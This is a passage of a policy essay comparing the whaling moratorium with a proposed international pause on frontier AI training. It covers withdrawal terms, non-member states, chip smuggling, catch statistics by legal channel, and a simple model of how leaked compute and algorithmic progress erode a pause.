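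The first increase should also be small. The Commission could have tested the RMP with a modest catch from one abundant stock, under foreign observers, and stopped if something went wrong. An AI treaty could triple the limit and then wait a year. Raising the limit is riskier than a trial catch because a dangerous model may be hard to recall, so any model built under the higher limit should stay at a guarded site until the tests are over.

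The IWC's talks failed largely over inspectors, whom the moratorium had never required. A pause under the MIRI draft would start with one advantage, because inspectors would be in place from the first months and nobody could later cite their absence as a reason to refuse to relax the pause.

### Leaving an AI pause

The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During that time the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters under supervision, so that it can't start dangerous training after it leaves. Finke would let a state leave after four months if it cites extraordinary events, and wouldn't require it to give up its chips.

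The two periods serve opposite purposes. Finke imagines a state outside the treaty that was far behind but now has enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. His period is meant to free the members in time to stay ahead of it. Companies plan to build the largest data centres in about twelve months at best, but one developer finished a frontier site in around four, so he chooses four months. Scher and colleagues would want the members to stop such a state rather than race it, and their twelve months are meant to give the remaining members time to dismantle a leaver's capacity.

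Finke's calculation depends on a limit so high that reaching it takes a very large data centre, so it wouldn't work with the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold. A thousand H100s, which a company can install in an existing building, can reach that threshold in a little over three weeks. An outsider could therefore cross it long before any member's four months had passed.

A small state that withdrew might hand over its chips, because the others could cut off its supplies or take harsher action. The United States or China would leave mainly to use the chips, so it would have a strong reason to keep them. It would apparently also keep its veto on the Council during the twelve months of notice, and could block any attempt to make it comply.

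Great powers observe notice periods when waiting does them little harm. The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and left six months later, as the treaty required. Japan also kept to the IWC's timetable for withdrawal. North Korea was less willing to wait under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave the required three months' notice in 1993, suspended that notice a day before its withdrawal would have taken effect, and claimed in 2003 that it had only one more day to wait. Finke notes that many governments still don't accept that North Korea left, but the dispute did not stop it from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

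The duty to surrender chips may also make powerful states less likely to leave openly. By staying, they can obstruct the Council and block findings against themselves while keeping their chips. This is in some ways better than an open race, because inspectors remain in the country, but other states could be left observing a pause that one side no longer follows.

Technology could restrain a departing state more than a promise could. Finke refers to proposals under which members would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt the others' development by withholding its key. A departing state's chips would then stop working when its partners refused to renew the keys. He assumes no such system exists yet, which is sensible for a treaty signed soon. Until one does, the twelve months' notice would be useful mostly for inspection, which would show the other members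 what the departing state has. They could also stop all chip deliveries to it on the day it gives notice.

Japan killed fewer whales after it left the International Whaling Commission, but the reasons offer little comfort for an AI pause. Japan gave up a distant and unprofitable hunt, and other international law still restricted its whaling on the high seas. A state that left an AI pause with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the Strict Threshold, in about 23 days.

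### States that never join

Some countries were outside the whaling regime from the start, and businesses from member countries used some of them to avoid its rules. In the 1970s a ship called the *Sierra* hunted whales in the Atlantic under the flags of Somalia and later Cyprus, neither of which belonged to the IWC. It sold its meat to Japan, an IWC member. The Commission asked members to stop importing whale products from non-members and to stop supplying them with ships and equipment. American pressure also helped. After the United States threatened Chile, Peru and South Korea with a ban on their fish in 1978, all three joined the IWC within about a year.

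Scher and colleagues hope for something similar on a larger scale. They write that a halt "must extend to all countries", but they don't think every country has to sign. A coalition led by the United States and China would control the supply of advanced chips, and a state that can't obtain thousands of them can't train a frontier model, whether or not it has signed. Where incentives and sanctions failed, the coalition could suppress any remaining AI development until it posed no threat.

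This argument is strongest for new chips, because few companies can make them. Most existing capacity is also in the two leading countries. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power of the AI supercomputers it tracked was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China.

A chip embargo does nothing about the chips a country already has until they wear out. A coalition relying on an embargo would have to get hold of existing stocks before announcing it, or accept that some non-members could train above the limit for several years.

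Smuggling is another problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. MIRI could fairly reply that China would now be helping to enforce the rules, and that a register of every chip would make losses easier to notice. But a coalition would need to stop much smaller quantities than these, because the draft makes anything above 16 H100s subject to inspection.

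Finke is more pessimistic about non-members. He argues for a short notice period because he assumes that members can't reliably prevent or even predict a non-member's chip purchases. He accepts that this might change if governments monitored computing power on a large scale, as the MIRI draft would have them do. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the monitoring would work. If it did, Finke would lose his main reason for letting members leave, and he says he would then drop the withdrawal clause altogether.

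Better algorithms favour Finke's side over time. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a non-member with a fixed stock of chips can train a model in its fourth year that would have needed 27 times as many chips in its first. The draft's research ban binds only its members, but outsiders would have fewer new ideas to copy if the leading laboratories stopped publishing them.

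A coalition could at least keep its own companies from using non-members the way Japan's meat traders used the *Sierra*. The draft already forbids members to fund or host prohibited research. It should also require them to punish any of their citizens or companies that train above the limit abroad, including through subsidiaries and rented servers. A non-member would then have to rely on its own money and researchers, and few of the countries likely to stay out have enough of either.

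## How much whaling continued, and how much leakage an AI pause could bear

Whalers killed 62,261 whales between the 1985/86 season, the first with catch limits of zero, and the end of 2022. This is the sum of the entries in the IWC's catch list, which excludes whales that drowned in fishing nets. Each entry gives the legal basis of the hunt, so the total can be broken down by channel.

| Channel | Whales killed | Share | Main hunters |
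|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | 27,702 | 44% | Norway 16,127; Soviet Union 6,056; Japan 5,519 |
| Special permit | 18,557 | 30% | Japan 17,637 |
| Aboriginal subsistence | 12,558 | 20% | Greenland, Chukotka, Alaska |
| Outside the treaty | 1,818 | 3% | Japan 1,136 since July 2019; Indonesia |
| Reservation | 1,454 | 2% | Iceland |
| Reported infractions | 172 | 0.3% | South Korea |

Infractions are illegal catches that member governments reported, so 172 is a minimum. DNA tests of market meat in South Korea suggest the true number is higher. Even so, governments had authorised nearly all the whaling on the list.

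Much of the whaling under objection came at the start. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union killed 12,327 whales under objection by the end of 1987, a fifth of all whales killed through any channel over 37 years.

### How the catch moved between channels

Japan has used three channels in turn, and its average catch fell each time it changed.

| Japan's legal basis | Period | Whales killed | Average per year |
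|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | 1985/86 to 1987 | 5,519 | about 2,760 |
| Special permits | 1987/88 to mid-2019 | 17,637 | about 550 |
| Outside the treaty | July 2019 to 2022 | 1,136 | about 325 |

The averages don't show that Japan's research catch more than quadrupled by 2005. Closing the first channel cut the catch sharply, but this growth later reversed part of the cut.

Norway whaled first under its objection to the moratorium, then under research permits, then under its objection again. Iceland started with research permits, left the IWC, rejoined, used permits again and then switched to its reservation. The IWC lists no Icelandic catch for the ten years Iceland was not a member, probably because Iceland had sold most of its whale meat to Japan, an IWC member, and members were not supposed to buy from non-members.

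WWF's *Total Whales Killed in Whaling Operations* (2010), which leaves out subsistence hunting, shows the combined effect. The count fell from 4,969 whales in 1985/86 to 289 in 1991/92, then rose to 1,921 in 2005/06. For a few years, the ban came close to stopping commercial and research whaling, even though the opt-outs were available throughout. American pressure explains much of the fall, and catches grew again after that pressure weakened.

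An AI developer could switch from one legal exception to another faster than a whaling fleet could. If a treaty ended its exemption for safety research but kept one for defence, the developer could continue the same training run, with the same staff and chips, under a new defence contract.

### Catches before and after the ban

The Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, a Norwegian office that collected catch reports from 1930, published its last figures in 1984. The table combines the Bureau's figures with the IWC's list. The two sources assign Antarctic seasons to different years, but this barely affects the trend.

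| Year | Large whales | Minke whales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 31,905 | 11,662 | 43,567 |
| 1978 | 13,638 | 9,078 | 22,716 |
| 1982 (the vote) | 2,050 | 11,660 | 13,710 |
| 1983 | 1,683 | about 10,140 | about 11,820 |
| 1986 | 852 | 5,875 | 6,727 |
| 1992 | 82 | 539 | 621 |
| 2005 | 380 | 1,939 | 2,319 |
| 2022 | 580 | 810 | 1,390 |

Catches had already fallen by more than two-thirds in the eight years before the vote, and earlier IWC rules account for much of the decline. In 1979 the IWC banned factory ships from hunting anything except minke whales, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency and Animal Welfare Institute's *Commercial whaling* (2018). The catch of large whales dropped from 10,668 that year to 3,542 the next.

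The minke catch hardly changed between 1974 and the vote in 1982, but by 1992 it had fallen by 95 per cent. Earlier limits had already ended most other whaling, so the moratorium was mainly a ban on killing minke whales.

A rival explanation for the later fall is that people had stopped wanting whale products, which is largely true of oil. World production of whale oil fell from about 810,000 barrels in 1973/74 to 39,000 in 1982/83, and the number of catcher boats fell from 166 to 23. But production of meat and blubber held steady at around 45,000 tons a year from 1979/80 to 1982/83.

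Whalers were also filling their quotas. In 1982/83 they killed all 7,072 minke whales that the IWC allowed in the Southern Hemisphere, all 536 Bryde's whales in the western North Pacific and all 100 sei whales off Iceland. Demand for meat in 1983 was still strong enough to support a larger hunt than the rules permitted. Norwegian whalers today, by contrast, take about a quarter of their quota.

Catches by the countries that never objected to the ban, or soon withdrew their objection, are further evidence that it mattered. Brazil, Iceland, Peru, South Korea and Spain killed 1,827 whales between them in 1983 and none in 1990. Of the five, only Iceland has licensed a commercial hunt since. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union, which at first kept their objections, killed about 9,500 whales in 1983 and 332 in 1990, excluding the subsistence hunt in Chukotka. But by 2005 Japan and Norway were back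 up to 1,882, a fifth of the three countries' 1983 total.

If whalers had gone on killing 11,800 whales a year from 1986 to 2022, they would have killed about 437,000. They actually killed about 57,000, which suggests the moratorium saved roughly 380,000. That estimate is probably too high, because demand for whale meat did eventually fall. If the catch would have shrunk by 5 per cent a year anyway, the moratorium saved about 140,000 whales. In either case, American trade threats were partly responsible for the reduction.

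### Which whales recovered

Humpbacks are the best-known success. About 50,000 were migrating to their Antarctic feeding grounds in September 2026, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). But the IWC had banned the hunting of humpbacks and blue whales worldwide by 1966, and large-scale Soviet cheating ended in 1972. Humpbacks would probably have recovered without the moratorium, as long as those protections held.

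Fin whales in the Southern Hemisphere were also protected before the moratorium, in 1976. The moratorium did most for minke whales, which were among the least depleted species. Scientists later estimated the Antarctic minke population at about 500,000, so the 1983 catch was under 2 per cent of the stock. Ending that hunt saved a great many whales, but the species would probably have survived without the ban.

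Recovery has also been uneven. Right whales in the eastern North Pacific have not yet recovered from Soviet catches, despite decades of protection. Even when a ban stops further killing, the remaining population may be too small to recover quickly.

### Is the Commission still needed?

The IWC's usefulness became a public dispute in 2024, when Bridgewater, Kim and colleagues argued in *Dismantle ‘zombie’ wildlife protection conventions once their work is done* that the whaling treaty should be wound up. Peter Bridgewater had once chaired the Commission. He and his co-authors praised the moratorium but thought the IWC had achieved little since. They proposed that national governments manage the remaining whaling and that other treaties take over the conservation work.

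In an interview for High North News' *Researchers*, Bridgewater said that members could already hunt whales in their own waters and that nothing could stop them, with or without the IWC. He thought whaling was very unlikely to revive on a large scale because few people want to eat whale. He also objected to the IWC's cost, although its net income from its 88 members was only about £1.6 million in 2022.

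More than thirty campaign groups replied in a joint statement, published by OceanCare, that credited the moratorium with saving hundreds of thousands of whales and preventing extinctions. The first claim is plausible, though close to the top of the range calculated above. The groups compare the present catch with an average of around 38,000 whales a year in earlier decades, but the catch was already far below that when the IWC voted. The claim about extinctions is weaker, because the most endangered species already had protection.

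The groups' best argument is about trade. CITES bans international trade in great whale products partly out of deference to the IWC. Without the moratorium, CITES members might lift that ban, and a hunter with a weak home market could then look for buyers abroad. The proposed replacements also have gaps. Iceland, Japan, Russia and the United States do not belong to the Convention on Migratory Species, so its ban on killing endangered species wouldn't bind them.

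Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency also argues, in *Is the International Whaling Commission (IWC) a ‘zombie’ organisation that should be disbanded?*, that the moratorium keeps new countries from starting commercial hunts. This claim is well founded, because only a few states hold opt-outs and a newcomer couldn't simply claim one. Her claim that the 2014 court ruling forced Japan out of the Antarctic is less convincing. Japan missed one season, then killed 1,337 whales there over the next four and stopped only when it left the treaty.

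Perry also points out that more than a quarter of the world's 92 species of whales, dolphins and porpoises are threatened. Many of these are small species that mostly die in fishing nets, so this doesn't show that the moratorium failed. Their decline is a reason to keep an organisation that works on fishing nets and ship collisions as well as whaling.

Present demand looks too weak for a large revival. In 2017 a Norwegian company gave away about 60 tonnes of whale meat it couldn't sell, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency and Animal Welfare Institute. A survey that year found that 81 per cent of Icelanders never ate whale. But decades of bans on hunting and trade may have helped weaken demand, so Bridgewater can't treat it as wholly independent of the rules he would abolish.

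On balance, the moratorium worked well as a limit on killing. In 2022 whalers killed about 1,000 whales outside the subsistence hunts, roughly 9 per cent of the total catch in 1983. Despite this leakage, the populations of most whale species are now stable or growing.

### Why one project can matter more than the total

A ban that stops 91 per cent of an activity can still fail if the remaining 9 per cent is enough to cause the harm. Economists therefore ask how the efforts of separate countries combine. Jack Hirshleifer described the main possibilities in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), and Barrett applied similar categories to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

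Some results depend on aggregate effort, the sum of what everyone does. Whale conservation roughly fits this description, because a stock loses the same number of animals whether one fleet kills 400 or four fleets kill 100 each. Norway's minke whales have numbered about 150,000 for two or three decades, according to High North News, and the 2026 catch of 418 was about 0.3 per cent of that. Because whales reproduce, a stock growing by even 1 per cent a year could absorb such a catch and still increase.

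Other results depend on the best single effort, or "best shot". One successful mission is enough to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. The most capable AI is also the product of one project, so if that model is dangerous, it matters little how many other projects have stopped.

Suppose ten equally advanced developers are training frontier models, and a pause stops nine of them. Total training falls by 90 per cent, but the tenth developer can still build the next model. That developer, or anyone who steals the model, could then copy it at almost no cost. A treaty meant to prevent any dangerous model from existing can therefore fail if a single member with enough chips does not comply.

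But frontier AI is only partly a best-shot problem. Developers learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and race to match each other's products, so if nine out of ten paused, the tenth would probably progress more slowly. Some harms also depend on the number of developers, since ten companies selling models that can help with cyberattacks give criminals more opportunities than one does. A pause with 10 per cent leakage would still reduce those harms, even if it did little to slow the frontier.

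### A simple model of leakage

A short calculation illustrates how leakage and better algorithms work together. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let *φ* be the size of the largest training run outside the pause, as a share of the largest run before it. Let *a* be the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. After *t* years, the outside run is equivalent to a run of size *φ* × *a*^*t* with the old methods. It matches the old frontier when that product reaches 1:

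*t* = ln(1/*φ*) / ln(*a*)

With *φ* = 5 per cent and *a* = 3, *t* is about 2.7 years.

The model assumes that:

- ability depends only on computation and the efficiency of training;
- efficiency keeps improving at a steady rate despite the pause;
- new methods help small runs as much as large ones;
- the outside project has enough data and skilled staff, and hasn't stolen a frontier model.

The value of *a* is uncertain. Scher and colleagues cite a factor of three. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei guessed about four, which seems to include some gains from hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues got a much lower figure for small models. They found that most of the measured gain between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help more as models get larger. The remaining improvements added up to less than a hundredfold gain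 over those eleven years, or a factor of at most about 1.5 a year.

These estimates mostly describe progress before AI systems did much of the research at leading companies. Progress at the frontier is probably faster now, so the table includes a factor of ten as a stress test. The last column adds hardware growth by assuming that the outside run grows by 40 per cent a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*a*) | Years to regain the old frontier, *φ* = 5% | *φ* = 1% | *φ* = 5%, run grows 40% a year |
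|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If *h* is the yearly growth factor of the outside run, the formula becomes *t* = ln(1/*φ*) / ln(*a* × *h*). An embargo could make *h* smaller than 1. If worn-out chips reduced the largest possible run by a fifth each year, *t* would rise from 2.7 years to 3.4.

The rate of progress, *a*, matters more than the size of the leak, *φ*. At *a* = 3, cutting *φ* from 5 to 1 per cent adds about a year and a half. Halving *a* to 1.5 while *φ* stays at 5 per cent adds almost five years. This is a strong argument for restricting research as well as chips. If a ban discouraged as many researchers as Scher expects, *a* could fall a good deal, but AI systems that do research could keep it high with very few people.

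These shares require fairly modest hardware. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train. Five per cent of that is 2.5×10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 took. About 5,800 H100s running at half their rated speed could finish a run of that size in 100 days, and about 1,200 could finish one that used 1 per cent of Grok 4's compute. Scher and colleagues are less confident that intelligence services could find sites this small, so both runs might escape notice.

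The limit in the MIRI draft also leaks in this sense. A permitted run just below 10^24 FLOP uses about 0.2 per cent of Grok 4's training compute. If research continued at *a* = 3, such a run would match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years without anyone breaking the rules.

### The same 9 per cent in both cases

At *a* = 3, a training run outside the pause with 9 per cent of the old frontier's computation would match that frontier in about 2.2 years. Whaling has continued at a similar share of the former catch, yet the moratorium has protected whales for four decades.

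Even this comparison is too favourable to AI, because 9 per cent of all training is different from 9 per cent of the largest run. Suppose five developers each did 20 per cent of all frontier training before the pause. If the leaked 9 per cent went to a single project, its largest run could be 45 per cent of the old maximum, and the project would catch up in about nine months. If twenty projects shared the 9 per cent equally, each could reach only 2.25 per cent of the old maximum and would need about three and a half years.

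Dividing the same catch among more fleets makes little difference to a whale stock, but in an AI pause, the concentration of leaked computing power may matter more than the total. Inspectors who can find only one hidden project should look for the largest, even if the smaller ones together use more chips.

### How much time a leaky pause could buy

Supporters of a pause can reply that a small outside project is still much slower than an unrestricted industry, and the model supports this. Suppose the danger begins with an AI system equivalent to ten times the old frontier. At *a* = 3, an outside project that starts at 5 per cent would take about 4.8 years to get there.

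Without a pause, leading developers would also use larger runs each year. If their computation grew fourfold and their methods improved threefold each year, they would reach the same point in about eleven months. Even with 5 per cent leakage, the pause would delay that point by nearly four years. With *a* = 10, the delay would be about 1.7 years.

That could be enough to matter, since Amodei hopes for only one or two extra years of research. By this standard, a pause can be worth having even if it leaks and is temporary.

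There are two serious objections. First, the project that reaches the dangerous level would have evaded or rejected the pause, so it would probably have less outside supervision than today's leading companies. A delay is worth less if it means that a reckless developer builds the first dangerous model instead of a cautious one. Second, the time helps only if researchers use it well and the project outside the pause adopts what they learn. A secret laboratory could ignore a proven safety method because it was expensive.

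Members that saw an outsider catching up could restart their own chips and overtake it within months, an option opponents of whaling never had. But restarting would end the pause, and it wouldn't help against a project nobody had discovered.

### Where the comparison with whaling fails

Much more money is at stake in AI than in whaling. Japan's research whaling earned at most about $65 million a year from meat sales in the mid-2000s. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent well over $300 billion on capital projects, much of it for AI data centres. Fishing rights once outweighed whaling for Japan, but it is hard to think of any trade privilege that would outweigh frontier AI.

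But low profits alone didn't end whaling. The Environmental Investigation Agency and Animal Welfare Institute reported that by 2018 the Icelandic company Hvalur had not made money from whaling for some time and kept going with income from its other holdings. Governments and owners may continue an activity out of pride or a desire for independence. AI's military value would give them a much stronger reason, so the whaling record probably understates the pressure on a pause.

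Fewer countries can train frontier AI than could hunt whales, which is an advantage for a pause. Around ten countries hunted whales commercially in the early 1980s, and any other country with a fishing boat and a harpoon gun could have joined them. The IWC needed several reluctant whaling states to comply, whereas an agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier training, because most AI computing capacity is in those two countries. But a pause could hardly survive if either country refused, while the moratorium survived Norway's refusal and Japan's departure.

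A large data centre should be easier to spot than a factory ship, because it stays in one place and draws a great deal of power, while the ship spends months at sea. But whalers eventually had to sell their meat, which scientists could test. A developer that broke a pause could keep its model private and use it for research or military planning, so there might be no product for anyone to examine.

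The largest difference may be how far a mistake can be undone. When the IWC learned that a stock was in trouble, it could cut the catch, as it did for Alaska's bowheads, and the surviving whales could breed. Governments can't reliably recall a model once someone has copied its weights, and if MIRI is right about superintelligence, one uncontrolled system could kill everyone. People who think that outcome very unlikely could reasonably tolerate much more leakage, because they would expect governments to be able to contain the damage from a violation.

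The motives for the two bans also differ. Norway could accept the evidence on minke numbers, reject the moral argument against whaling and keep hunting without harming itself. A government that built uncontrollable AI would endanger its own people and everyone else. If it believes the danger is real, it has a selfish reason to comply that Norway never had. If it doesn't, it would see the pause much as Norway saw the moratorium, as a rule that foreigners had imposed on a safe and useful industry.
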